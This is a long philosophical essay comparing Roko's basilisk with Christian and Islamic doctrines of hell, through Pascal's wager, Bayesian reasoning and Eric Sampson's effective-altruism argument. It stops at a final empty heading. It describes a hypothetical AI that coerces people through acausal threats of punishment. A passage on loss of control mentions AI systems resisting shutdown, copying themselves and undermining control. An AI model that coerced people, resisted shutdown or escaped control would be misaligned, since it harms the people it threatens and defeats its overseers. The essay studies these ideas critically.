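# Speculative Threats That Cannot Be Tested: How Much Evidence Should They Need?

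## What the two threats say, and the terms for comparing them

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence (AI) that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. A user named Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality. People have compared it ever since with the much older religious teaching that some people suffer endless punishment or loss after death. If a person can reasonably set aside a warning of eternal punishment by a god, can they set aside a warning of punishment by a future AI on the same grounds? Many people ignore hell without having studied theology, and most of them would probably ignore the basilisk too. But it is not obvious that the same reason justifies ignoring both, and perhaps people should take both seriously.

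Nobody can check either threat in time, because any decisive observation would come after death in one case and after the machine exists in the other.

### Roko's argument

Roko was responding to a particular proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had suggested that a very powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which is roughly what humanity would want after further thought and moral progress. Roko asked how such an AI might treat the people who came before it. In plain steps, the argument runs:

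1. People eventually build a superintelligent AI with benevolent aims of this kind.
2. Once it exists it prevents a great deal of death and suffering, so by its own aims it ought to have existed sooner.
3. It cannot reach into the past and hurry anyone up. But people in the past can think about it, and if they expect it to punish those who understood the stakes and held back, some of them will do more.
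4. The AI therefore has a reason to commit itself to the punishment.
5. Anyone who foresees this now feels pressed to help. Someone who has never thought about it feels no such pressure, so the AI gains nothing by threatening that person.

Oddly, the threat works on people who will never have any contact with the one who makes it. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the episode illustrates this with two computer programs, Alice and Bob. Bob does not exist yet, but Alice has his complete source code. She can read that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she does not. If she is certain that Bob will one day exist, reading the code is enough to put her under pressure. A threat that works through the victim's prediction of the threatener is an acausal threat. The most disputed point in the argument is whether a real AI would bother to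 carry one out when the past is already fixed.

The post made a narrower threat than most retellings describe. It applied to potential donors who knew about existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. A longer extract survives in *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong. In that extract, people who ignore the problem get a world "of fun and plenty", while perhaps the less generous half of the donors get "a living hell". The extract gives no duration for this punishment, though popular versions usually make it eternal.

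Many of these donors would be dead by the time the AI arrived, so in the usual telling it punishes simulations of them, built from whatever data it can gather. The threat then needs a further assumption, because it works only on people who care what happens to such a copy. RationalWiki's article calls the whole premise meaningless for anyone who does not regard the copy as themselves. That seems too strong, since a person can dread the torture of a stranger. Hell doctrines have no exact counterpart to the assumption about copies, because they teach that the person who lived is the one who suffers.

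Roko offered this as an objection to CEV, not as a reason to donate. He argued that if an AI with that goal would torment the people who had tried to reduce the risks, nobody should build one, and its designers should pick a goal that rules out such threats. Later accounts often describe his argument as a pitch for money. Readers on LessWrong broadly rejected it, but Yudkowsky's ban on the topic and talk of distressed readers gave many outsiders the opposite impression. The fullest account of that reception is LessWrong's own, but the critics at RationalWiki also accept that neither LessWrong nor its founder advocated the basilisk as true. They complain that both advocated most of the premises behind it.

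### Hell in Christianity and Islam

Christians have disagreed about hell since the early centuries of the church. The majority view in the Western churches has been that the damned suffer consciously and forever. Its defenders cite a sentence in the Gospel of Matthew in which the wicked go to eternal punishment and the righteous to eternal life. Augustine argued in the fifth century that "eternal" cannot mean "endless" for one group and something shorter for the other. Catholic teaching holds that hell is eternal and that its chief punishment is separation from God.

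Annihilationists hold that the damned eventually cease to exist. Seventh-day Adventists teach this, and the English evangelical John Stott gave it cautious support in the 1980s. They consider this punishment eternal because it is never reversed. Universalists expect God to save everyone in the end, some of them after a long and painful purification. Gregory of Nyssa held this view in the fourth century, and it has prominent defenders today, though most churches do not teach it.

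The Qur'an describes hell (*Jahannam*) as a fire. Most Sunni theologians have taught that unbelievers remain in it forever while sinful Muslims eventually leave. The Mu'tazilites, an early rationalist school, taught that a Muslim who died without repenting of a grave sin would also stay there forever. In the fourteenth century, Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya argued that God's mercy would end the punishment even for unbelievers. The idea that the damned cease to exist has had a much smaller following in Islam than in Christianity.

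The traditions also disagree about who is in danger. Some Christians hold that only explicit faith in Christ saves. The Second Vatican Council, in the 1960s, allowed that people who do not know the gospel through no fault of their own may be saved. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, excused people who had never heard the message of Islam or had heard only a distorted version of it. On these more lenient views, as with Roko's AI, a person who has never heard the warning is safer than one who has heard it and done nothing.

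### Pascal's wager

The best-known way of reasoning about hell without first settling whether it exists comes from the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal, though *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson, notes that al-Ghazali proposed a version long before him. This reasoning uses credences and expected values. A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Alan Hájek and Jackson, gives the example of a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = $4.50, and declining it has an expected value of $0, so a person who cares only about the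 money should take it.

Pascal applied the same arithmetic to belief in God. In the simplest version, which Jackson sets out, *p* is a person's credence that God exists, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the finite gains and losses of living with or without religion if there is no God.

| | God exists (credence *p*) | God does not exist (credence 1 − *p*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | +∞ (heaven) | *f*₁ | +∞ |
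| Do not believe | −∞ (hell) | *f*₂ | −∞ |

Infinity multiplied by any ordinary positive number is still infinity, so belief has the higher expected value whether *p* is 0.5 or 0.0001. The table leaves out other possible gods, who might punish what this one rewards (the many-gods objection).

Hájek and Jackson doubt that the lower left cell is faithful to Pascal. Pascal wrote that God's justice toward the outcast is less vast than his mercy toward the elect, so they give damnation a finite value. Their version of the wager relies only on the infinite reward. Rival doctrines of hell also change this cell. Annihilation would put a finite number there, which still leaves an infinite gap between the rows. If God saves everyone, both rows lead to heaven and the afterlife gives no reason to prefer either, although Jackson points out that a wager could still appeal to the benefits of religion before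 death.

A table for the basilisk would have "help" and "do not help" as its rows, and "the AI comes and punishes" and "it does not" as its columns. Unlike Pascal's argument, Roko's relies on a threat and offers no infinite reward. The value of *p* also depends on what people choose. Believing in a god does not make that god more likely to exist, but helping to build the AI makes its arrival more likely, and if everyone refused there would be nothing to fear. So Roko could use the same threat as a reason for refusing.

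Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion and AI, has studied the resemblance. When she announced her research in *Don't Read This Post* (2016), she declined to judge the argument's logic and asked how a community that defines itself as secular distinguishes its own ideas from religious ones. Her later paper, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats the basilisk as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns of commitment and expectation in settings not thought of as religious. In Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, she finds it interesting that this "explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes". In an interview, Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, she called the basilisk an example of the "eternal tormentor model of AI" and traced much thinking about the future to a specifically Protestant, Western European set of stories and to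 a simplified picture of God as all-knowing and all-powerful.

Singler's account concerns where the idea of the basilisk came from. An idea with religious origins can still be true, so the basilisk's likeness to hell does not refute it. But the likeness may affect how much anyone should infer from the fact that people thought of the basilisk.

### Evidence, and why credences are rarely zero

Bayes' rule describes how a credence should change when new evidence arrives. For a claim *H* and an observation *E*,

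P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*).

Suppose 1 person in 100 has a certain disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the people who have it and 10% of those who do not. Among 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. So 9 of the 108 people who test positive have the disease, and a positive result should raise the credence that a person has it from 0.01 to 9/108, or about 0.08.

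A positive result is nine times as probable if the person is ill (90%) as if the person is healthy (10%). This figure of nine is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. An observation with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's belief. Singler's history is relevant because people who grew up among stories of a tormenting god might sooner or later imagine a tormenting machine, whether or not one is ever coming. If they would, the appearance of the idea on a web forum has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Sceptics about religion can say something similar of hell, since a priest or a ruler may find the doctrine useful even if it is false. Believers will reply that they have other evidence, such as scripture, testimony and religious experience, and the weight of that evidence is a separate question.

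Under Bayes' rule, a person who starts with a credence of exactly zero can never raise it, whatever evidence turns up, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Partly for this reason, many philosophers accept a principle that Hájek and Jackson call regularity, which says that a rational person gives zero credence only to impossibilities. The principle matters a great deal to Pascal's argument, because giving God's existence zero credence is the simplest way to avoid his conclusion. Regularity rules out that response if God's existence is possible. It also rules out giving the basilisk zero credence, provided the story contains no hidden contradiction.

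Not everyone accepts regularity. Hájek and Jackson observe that in standard probability theory, the chance that a radium atom decays at exactly noon is zero, yet it could happen. Some philosophers keep regularity by using infinitesimals, positive quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number. Others doubt that people have precise credences in such matters. Hájek has argued that the wager fails if a person's credence may be a range that includes zero.

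Even a person who accepts regularity learns very little from it about either threat, because it requires only that a credence be above zero, by any amount. A few months after his post, Roko wrote that the probability of harm he had in mind was "not a very small one", and put it at something like 1 in 500. A credence of 1 in a trillion trillion would satisfy regularity equally well. Both threats may start as mere possibilities, which nobody has ruled out and no positive evidence supports, and regularity gives no reason to raise the credence in either.

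### Three levels of attention

People who say that a threat "deserves attention" can mean that it deserves brief consideration, investigation, or action. Considering it briefly means hearing the argument, seeing what it assumes, and checking whether any step is plainly false, which takes minutes. Investigating it might take months of reading in theology or decision theory, or money for other people's research. Acting on it could mean a major commitment, perhaps giving away an income or joining a religion. A non-zero credence might justify a few minutes of consideration, but justifying such a commitment would take a further argument and very likely more evidence.

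People can act on a threat without obeying it. Roko took his argument seriously enough to propose a different goal for AI, which is closer to resistance than to obedience. Someone who thinks the basilisk story unlikely can still supply money and labour if the basilisk wants them, whereas many hell doctrines require faith. Jackson discusses the difficulty that people may be unable to believe something just because believing it would benefit them. Some defenders of the wager reply that people need only act as if God exists, by praying and going to church, but that may not satisfy the God in question.

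### The broader claim about AI

The basilisk is easy to confuse with the much more common worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. One form of that worry is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is, and some consider it implausible. Researchers can look for early signs of it, but nobody has a comparable test for a future machine's intention to punish people who are alive today. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists several signs of loss of control that researchers already study, including whether AI systems resist shutdown and whether they can copy themselves without human help. It also reports that current systems sometimes use their limited abilities to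 undermine control.

The probabilities are usually of a different order as well. *AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, informally surveyed people who work on AI safety about how likely human extinction is within the next decade. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and the essay's own estimate was about 1%. As the essay acknowledges, most of these people chose their jobs because they were worried, so their answers are better evidence of how they reason than of the true risk. Still, a 10% chance of dying is reason enough to care without a special theory of tiny probabilities. A commenter replied that the comparison with Pascal is aimed at a different claim, that preventing extinction outweighs everything else because an astronomical number of people might live in the far future. That claim does multiply a small probability by a vast number, but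 it too is separate from the basilisk.

Evidence for loss of control gives Roko's argument only limited support, because the two threats involve different kinds of AI. Roko's AI is the result of successful safety work. It holds humanity's considered values and punishes people out of benevolence. Loss of control involves a system that escapes because it has the wrong goals, and signs of such systems suggest, if anything, that the benevolent AI will be hard to build. Rapid progress in AI makes some kind of superintelligence more probable, which supports part of the first step of Roko's argument, but it does not make the AI in the later steps more likely to punish people who were slow to build it.

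## The case for taking both kinds of threat seriously

People who work to prevent human extinction already devote money and careers to preventing disasters that will probably never happen. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe justifies that work, anyone who thinks hell is about as likely to exist seems obliged to put similar effort into addressing that threat. The philosopher Eric Sampson, in *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell* (2025), directs this argument at effective altruists, who use evidence and careful reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. His main targets are secular longtermists, who give great weight to protecting people in the far future. The paper appears in volume 11 of *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of Religion*, and Sampson also summarized it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers replied.

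Sampson asks donors to protect other people, for example by paying missionaries, whereas Pascal asks his readers to believe in God. Sampson's argument avoids the usual difficulties about believing in God for the sake of a reward, because an atheist can fund a mission as easily as a malaria charity.

### Sampson's dilemma

Sampson calls his threat "religious catastrophe". In it, trillions of people go to hell, or something like it, for all eternity because they rejected the one true God or religion. His argument runs:

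1. Religious catastrophe would be at least as bad as the worst disasters that effective altruists try to prevent, including extinction.
2. Its probability is at least comparable to theirs.
3. So, by effective altruists' own standards, it is at least as important.
4. They must therefore either adopt it as a cause or drop every risk whose reduction has a similar or lower expected value. Sampson thinks that would be most or all of them.

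The claim that hell would be worse than extinction depends on duration. Extinction would kill a finite number of people and prevent a finite number of lives, because the universe will eventually become unable to support life. Suffering in hell would never stop, so its total is either infinite or grows without limit. Sampson also asks readers who distrust infinities to compare eternal hell for trillions with a nuclear war that leaves nobody alive, and few people who picture both would hesitate to call hell worse.

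Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, however, so trillions can go to hell only if humanity survives for a long time. Extinction would therefore prevent most of the religious catastrophe. A longtermist who took hell seriously could not simply add it to a list of causes, because the possibility of hell might make a long future look worse than a short one.

Sampson takes the probabilities of accepted risks from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source within the next hundred years.

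| Ord's estimate (2020) | Source of the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | AI with the wrong goals |
| 1 in 30 each | Engineered pandemics; unforeseen risks from human activity |
| 1 in 50 | Other risks from human activity |
| 1 in 1,000 each | Nuclear war; climate change; other environmental damage |
| 1 in 10,000 each | Supervolcanoes; natural pandemics |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Asteroids and comets |
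| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Exploding stars |

These are Ord's judgments rather than measured frequencies, and many people who work on AI safety now give higher figures for AI. They also vary enormously. A credence in hell of 1 in 100,000 would be ten times Ord's figure for asteroids but only a hundredth of his figure for nuclear war. A donor who ignored anything below 1 in 1,000 would drop asteroids and hell but keep AI and engineered pandemics.

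Sampson can reply that infinite badness makes up for the lower probability. But by the same reasoning, people should hand their wallets to any stranger who threatens them with infinite torture for refusing, a version of Pascal's mugging. Sampson acknowledges this problem and says that people may ignore a threat if its probability is vanishingly small, but that the probability of hell is not that small. His argument therefore needs evidence about how likely hell is.

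### The evidence he offers

Sampson's summary lists considerations that, in his view, make a near-zero credence in hell unreasonable, though it gives no specific probability. Some are traditional arguments for God, such as the fine-tuning argument, which takes the fact that the laws of physics are suitable for life as a sign of design. Others concern religious belief and experience. Sampson counts 33% of humanity as Christian and 24.1% as Muslim, so at least 57% belong to religions that teach heaven and hell. Over the centuries, millions of people have reported religious experiences connected with these two faiths.

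Sampson also cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a large poll of professional philosophers, in which 18.83% of respondents accepted or leaned toward theism and 7.21% were agnostic. He reasons that if only a third of the theists believe in hell, then so do about 6% of the respondents, whom he counts among the most sceptical people on the planet. He puts the share of theists among specialists in the philosophy of religion at 77.77%.

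He then asks what could justify a near-zero credence in every religion of this kind. Atheists have serious arguments, including the existence of evil and the variety of religions, but Sampson doubts that these are so much better than the opposing arguments. He also asks where else philosophers claim to be nearly certain that a widely believed philosophical thesis is false. Longtermists may find this question hard to dismiss, because they sometimes defend their own surprising claims by saying that a tiny probability would be overconfident.

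The challenge has force even for someone who doubts each religious claim involved. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that God exists, a 1 in 20 chance that there is an eternal hell if God exists, and a 1 in 10 chance that, if there is such a hell, people go there for rejecting the right religion. The combined probability is 1 in 4,000, which is higher than Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes. To get down to 1 in a million, the person would need to give each step a probability of about 1 in 100. Plenty of atheists would do so, but they would then have to defend that much confidence at every step.

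### What belief in hell is worth as evidence

One commenter on Sampson's summary accepts that there are philosophical arguments for God but sees none for hell. The commenter says that for everything beyond God's existence, Sampson relies on many "apes" (humans) holding a certain creed, and that what apes believe is evidence of little beyond ape psychology. This goes too far as a general rule, because humans also hold every scientific belief. How much a belief counts as evidence depends on how people came to hold it, and whether they would have done so even if it were false.

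However, God's existence would not by itself establish that hell exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* gives the example of a murdered child. If the child's existence ended with the murder, many Christians and atheists could agree that no just and loving God exists. A theist who reasons this way has grounds to expect an afterlife in which victims receive some compensation, but the example gives no reason to expect endless punishment for people who picked the wrong religion. Antony Flew, a well-known atheist philosopher who came to believe in God late in life, still expected no afterlife.

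The 57% figure has a similar weakness, because no single version of the threat has the support of 57% of humanity. The figure includes every member of the two religions, even annihilationists and universalists. Strict believers on each side may also expect members of the other religion to go to hell.

In a longer comment on Sampson's summary, Cody Fenwick argues that hell is extremely unlikely, even less likely than a catastrophic asteroid impact, because asteroids at least exist and have hit the Earth before. Sampson had quoted the passage in Matthew where Christ separates people as a shepherd separates sheep from goats. Fenwick points out that this is plainly a metaphor and that its "eternal punishment" may mean a final death. He thinks someone with divine knowledge of so terrible a danger would surely have described it clearly. He doubts that the Qur'an is independent evidence, because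 it came later and under Christian influence. He also shares the common suspicion that people invent such threats to control others.

A Muslim would reject the point about the Qur'an, and a Christian might answer that many important teachings in the Gospels come as parables. Still, Fenwick gives reasons for a low number, as Sampson had asked. It is much harder to say whether those reasons justify a number of one in a million or less.

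Sampson anticipates some of this. He replies to annihilationists that each of the damned would still lose an infinite amount of value. If readers think a good God would not torture anyone, he replies that hell could be milder, perhaps eternal disappointment. In both cases, he adds that the problem remains for anyone not justifiably certain there is no eternal hell. Like regularity, this allows the credence to be minute, but Sampson needs a probability comparable to that of nuclear war, or at least of an asteroid impact.

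### What the philosophers' opinions add

Fenwick's most precise objection concerns the 6% of philosophers who, by Sampson's estimate, believe in hell. Even if philosophers are unusually sceptical on average, this group may not be. Basketball players are tall on average, but the shortest 6% of them may be of ordinary height. Sampson could make the weaker claim that these philosophers have at least been trained in judging arguments, which seems fair. The 6% is also partly a guess, because he assumes that a third of theist philosophers believe in hell and calls this playing it safe.

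Even if the share of believers were accurate, it would not be the probability that hell exists. Suppose 6% of philosophers give hell a credence of 0.9 and the other 94% give it 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average of these credences is about 0.054, or 1 in 18. The geometric mean of the odds, another common way of combining opinions, gives about 1 in 5,000. If the disbelievers instead say one in a billion, the ordinary average hardly changes, but the geometric method gives about 1 in 250 million. The answer depends heavily on the method and on whether the disbelievers' confidence is justified. Sampson cited the survey partly to cast doubt on that confidence, so the survey alone cannot settle the matter.

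The specialists seem to be better witnesses because they know the arguments best. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay by a philosopher who came to theism through these arguments, gives a figure of 69.5% for the same survey, which is lower than Sampson's but still a clear majority. One objection is that people take up the philosophy of religion because they are already religious. The essay concedes that this has some merit, but argues that selection also works in the other direction. If students find philosophy hostile to religion, believers will tend to leave it, and the profession as a whole will look more atheist than the arguments warrant. Sampson likewise wonders whether the 18.83% is too low for this reason.

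If selection distorts both figures, neither is much use for judging the arguments. It would help more to know how many people changed their minds after years of study, and in which direction. The essay names Flew and the Catholic philosopher Edward Feser as people who came to theism by studying these arguments, but a few examples cannot show how common such changes are. The specialists were also answering a question about God, so their answers are evidence about hell only if we accept the further steps that Fenwick and others dispute.

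### Whether missionaries would help

Donors who compare causes need to know how much good their money would do, as well as how large each threat is. Fenwick objects that promoting the wrong religion might send more people to hell. Suppose a donor gives religion A a 3% chance of being true and religion B a 2% chance, and each teaches that everyone outside it is damned. By the donor's estimate, an unbeliever faces a 5% risk of damnation. Converting to A cuts that risk to 2%, but a follower of B who converts to A cuts it only from 3% to 2%. If the donor has the two probabilities the wrong way round, converting the follower of B to A increases that person's risk.

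Sampson would divide resources among religions according to their probability, arguing that a higher chance of the same infinite reward is better than a lower one. Fenwick thinks the problem is intractable because nobody has a reliable way to reach agreement on those probabilities. His objection seems strong where missionaries compete for each other's believers. It is weaker where they convert people who have no religion, unless God treats false belief as worse than none.

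Other teachings make the effect of a mission still less certain. If the lenient views of the Second Vatican Council and al-Ghazali are right, a missionary who reaches people for the first time and fails to persuade them could leave them worse off. Strict Calvinists believe that God has already chosen whom to save, in which case no donation changes how many are saved. In the passage from Matthew, the king condemns people who gave no food to the hungry, which might reassure an effective altruist who pays for famine relief. The verses that Sampson quotes from the Qur'an do threaten unbelievers, so these teachings do not refute his case, but a donor would have to settle many questions before paying for a single missionary. If Sampson's probabilities are roughly right, they support research into these questions much more clearly than they support missions.

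### Whether the argument reaches the basilisk

Sampson's summary does not mention Roko's basilisk, but his argument from infinity fails when applied to it. Roko's AI would exist inside the same universe that Sampson expects to run down, so it could not punish anyone forever. It would also spare everyone who had never understood the threat, which is most of humanity. Its punishments might still be worse than extinction if they were long and cruel enough, but that would need a separate argument.

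The evidence for the basilisk is also much weaker than the evidence for God. No large community believes in the basilisk, not even the readers of LessWrong, and nobody reports experiencing the AI as millions report experiencing God. The argument for it is mainly Roko's own disputed reasoning, whereas theism has a long tradition of arguments. Sampson argues for parity between hell and the risks that effective altruists already accept, but his argument does not support extending that parity to any threat that a person can invent.

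A defender of the basilisk could borrow his challenge and ask what justifies a near-zero credence. Suppose the chance that people build a superintelligence is 1 in 2, the chance that it has the benevolent aims Roko described is 1 in 20, the chance that it would punish anyone is 1 in 20, and the chance that punishing a copy matters to the original person is 1 in 10. The product is 1 in 8,000, half the figure for hell in the earlier example. Almost any story with a few steps will yield a non-negligible probability if each step gets a modest-looking one, which is a reason to distrust both results until somebody defends the separate numbers. For hell, Sampson can at least point to his list of considerations. For the basilisk, progress in AI supports the first number but provides little support for the others.

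Ozzie Gooen, another commenter on Sampson's summary, shows how easy it is to invent such threats. Gooen imagines a religion in which an infinite number of people go to hell for every person judged bad, all altered to feel more pain. If enormous stakes can outweigh a small probability, this religion should matter more than Christianity or Islam. Gooen takes this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, and is suspicious of people who follow the mathematics only until it leads to a religion they already favored. Sampson can answer that nobody believes in Gooen's religion and nothing supports it. But if that is reason enough to ignore it, the basilisk needs considerably more support than it has now to be taken seriously.

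The commenter JuliaHP raises a different problem, that campaigning against something can help bring it about. If nobody is thinking of creating a hell, an opponent may give them the idea, and people who dislike the opponent may even come to favour it. This objection has little force against Sampson, since a god's decision to create a hell presumably doesn't depend on what effective altruists say. It applies much better to the basilisk, which people would have to build.

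Effective altruists who set hell aside as too improbable can therefore set the basilisk aside too and keep working on pandemics and AI, provided they can defend the low credences. People who would hand over the wallet in Pascal's mugging can't do this, because they treat even a tiny probability as enough reason to act. They would have to take Gooen's religion seriously as well.

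## The case that religious warnings deserve more attention than invented threats

Like Gooen, critics of Pascal's wager have invented examples. They have imagined gods who save only people who step on every third crack in the sidewalk, gods who punish people in proportion to the number of insects they have killed, and gods who reward only those who prefer Chardonnay to all other wines. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack, 2012) collects these examples and discusses another at length, a god who saves people for wearing purple slippers indoors. If each of these gods gets a credence above zero and offers an infinite reward, Pascal's calculation gives no reason to prefer going to church over wearing the slippers. Several philosophers therefore argue that the calculation should include only some hypotheses. A good rule of this kind might include hell and exclude both the basilisk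 and the slipper god.

### Tradition

Jeff Jordan, one of the most prolific defenders of Pascal's wager, admits only hypotheses backed by a living tradition. As Pasternack explains this view, a tossed coin could land on its edge or hang in the air, but a sensible gambler considers only heads and tails. Jordan thinks people may likewise ignore invented hypotheses, such as the one about purple slippers. Many generations have examined the traditional religions, and Jordan regards those earlier thinkers as our "epistemic peers", people about as well placed to judge as we are.

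Jordan's rule excludes the basilisk, because the idea dates only from 2010, but keeps hell, which theologians have discussed for many centuries.

But that examination may be weak evidence that the warnings are true. Pasternack points out that Thomas Aquinas may have been as clever as Isaac Newton without knowing what Newton knew. Aquinas argued that moving things need a first mover, and the principle of inertia later undercut that argument. People also believed for centuries that demons spread disease. Theologians could check whether a doctrine of hell agreed with scripture and the rest of their theology, but not whether anyone was there. Dissent was also dangerous in many times and places, and people who face punishment for disagreeing tend to agree whether or not the doctrine is true.

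Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, argues that Jordan's restriction fails even as a repair to the wager. A hypothesis without a tradition is still possible, so nobody can reject it automatically. Every religion was new once, and under Jordan's rule the first people who heard of Christianity should have ignored it. We would also have to dismiss any warning about a new technology. Saka adds that even if we grant the restriction, Buddhism and other sincerely held religions remain, so the wagerer still has to choose among them.

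Pasternack also objects that an appeal to religious tradition will not persuade the atheists Pascal wanted to reach. He looks instead for rules that anyone who wagers must already accept. These rules exclude a trickster god who grants heaven on a whim, because nobody can calculate the value of serving him. They also exclude a god who deceives people about arithmetic, because anyone who believed in that god could not trust the calculation. Betting on universal salvation is pointless, because everyone is saved whatever they choose. To exclude the slipper god, Pasternack turns to Immanuel Kant, who held that practical reasoning presupposes a universe in which happiness ultimately matches moral worth. A god who damns good people over their footwear violates that presupposition.

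The basilisk would probably survive all of this. It rewards and punishes by a fixed rule, it doesn't change arithmetic, and the choice makes a difference. It is unjust, but Kant's principle concerns how things finally turn out, so it allows for unjust rulers who torture people, as many have. The principle seems more likely to rule out a hell for everyone outside one religion, however kind they were, than to rule out the basilisk. Pasternack does count faith in Christ among the requirements whose worth people conventionally accept, though a Kantian might dispute this. In a later chapter, *The Wager as Decision under Ignorance*, Pasternack (2018) worries that many of the usual filters exclude atheism along with the invented gods, which would be awkward for an argument meant to compare religion with atheism.

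### Simplicity

William Lycan and George Schlesinger proposed in 1989 that where the evidence does not decide between possible gods, people should favour the simplest. They thought the simplest god was an absolutely perfect being, because that one phrase describes it and implies its power, knowledge and goodness. A god who cares about Chardonnay is less simple because its interest in wine is an additional, unexplained fact.

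The basilisk does badly by this standard because Roko's story has several separate parts, and each added part usually makes the whole less probable. But the basilisk requires no new kind of being outside the physical world, so a person who measures simplicity by the number of new kinds of thing might consider it simpler than any god.

Even if Schlesinger's appeal to simplicity works, it also mainly supports belief in God, not belief in hell. The description "absolutely perfect being" doesn't include a place of endless punishment, and universalists think perfect goodness excludes one. A defender of hell has to add it, along with a rule about who goes there. Saka rejects the appeal to simplicity for much the same reasons as Jordan's appeal to tradition.

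### Live options and unthinkable ones

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James called a hypothesis "live" if it strikes the person who hears it as a real possibility. He imagines a letter from the Mahdi, the redeemer many Muslims expect, promising infinite happiness to those who confess him and darkness to everyone else. The reasoning would be exactly Pascal's, but it would have no effect on an audience of American Protestants, because for them the hypothesis is dead. James says they react the same way to Pascal's masses and holy water.

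This is hard to fault as a description of what people do. It explains why most people who hear of the basilisk, and many secular people who hear of hell, are not worried. But James says that liveness is a relation between a hypothesis and a particular thinker, and he traces it partly to fear, prejudice and imitation. The basilisk was live for the few readers it frightened. In an essay for the secular website Internet Infidels, the philosopher Raymond Bradley mocks the resulting advice as telling people to bet on the religion of their fathers or their peers.

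Lebens (2022) defends something close to that advice in *A Guide for the Jewish Undecided*. The book addresses Jews who value their Jewish identity but have not decided how observant to be. For someone rooted in that community, conversion to Christianity is "unthinkable", meaning that it plays no part in practical decisions. Such a person can still study Christianity in a philosophy seminar, and overwhelming evidence for it should change their mind. Without such evidence, Lebens argues, they are blameless and perhaps even praiseworthy for leaving Christianity out of their decisions, partly because their ancestors sacrificed so much to remain Jews. Pascal's choice then has only two options for them, an observant Jewish life or a secular one.

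Steven Gotlib, who reviewed the book, explains that if there is a 50% chance that God exists, and a 50% chance that God, if he exists, wants Jews to keep Jewish law, the chance of both is 25%. Lebens thinks it would be crazy for this audience not to commit at those odds. Gotlib objects that Catholics, Mormons and Muslims could all make the same argument, and Lebens agrees that they could. His conclusion is about what a person may reasonably do, given where they start, so it can hold for people whose religions contradict each other.

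Lebens offers no general reason to rank hell above the basilisk. He says that a rational person outside every religious community should treat the evidence of all religions equally, and many people who ask about hell and the basilisk belong to no such community. For someone within a community, his argument may well justify ignoring the basilisk, since nobody has ancestors who suffered for it, but it would equally justify a Jew rooted in the Jewish community in ignoring the Christian hell.

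### When many witnesses add up

In *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, Jackson tells people to wager on whichever religion they find most probable, without excluding any option by rule. She notes that Pascal argued for Christianity from fulfilled prophecy before presenting the wager. If we compare options by probability, we have to include the basilisk and judge it on its evidence. Religions have an advantage in that comparison because believers can point to texts, reports of miracles and the religious experiences that Sampson cites.

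Bayes' rule shows how much such reports can add. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

This holds if the reports are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, hearing one witness doesn't help us predict what the next will say.

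Suppose ten people report something, and each report is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises odds of 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 10. But if nine of the ten people are repeating what the first one told them, the odds only double, reaching 1 to 5,000.

Religious witnesses fall in between. A child who grows up in a Christian family learns what the presence of Christ is supposed to feel like, and may interpret a later experience accordingly. Someone whose experience goes against their upbringing is a better witness. Witnesses can also lack independence without copying each other, as when strangers see the same optical illusion. Suppose human minds and cultures would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing all these reports if there were no god. Then the reports are at least 1/20 as probable without a god as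 with one, so they can multiply the odds that a god exists by at most 20, even with a billion witnesses. If the chance is 1 in 2, they can at most double the odds.

Philosophers have debated the argument from common consent, which treats general belief in God as evidence that God exists, since antiquity. *The Common Consent Argument* says that human opinion does not make God exist and only gives people reason to think so. Loren Meierding used Bayes' theorem to argue that the inference is a valid inductive one, and expected better worldwide polling to support its premises. Réhault defends the more modest claim that widespread belief counts against atheism unless something outweighs it. This seems right to the extent that believers formed their views independently, which a headcount such as Sampson's 57% cannot measure.

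The few people who worry about the basilisk all got the idea, directly or indirectly, from Roko's post. The post was an argument rather than an observation, and anyone can examine the argument for themselves, so it makes little difference how many people it persuaded. A machine that does not exist yet could not have left witnesses, so the lack of them doesn't change how probable Roko's argument makes the basilisk.

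### From God to hell

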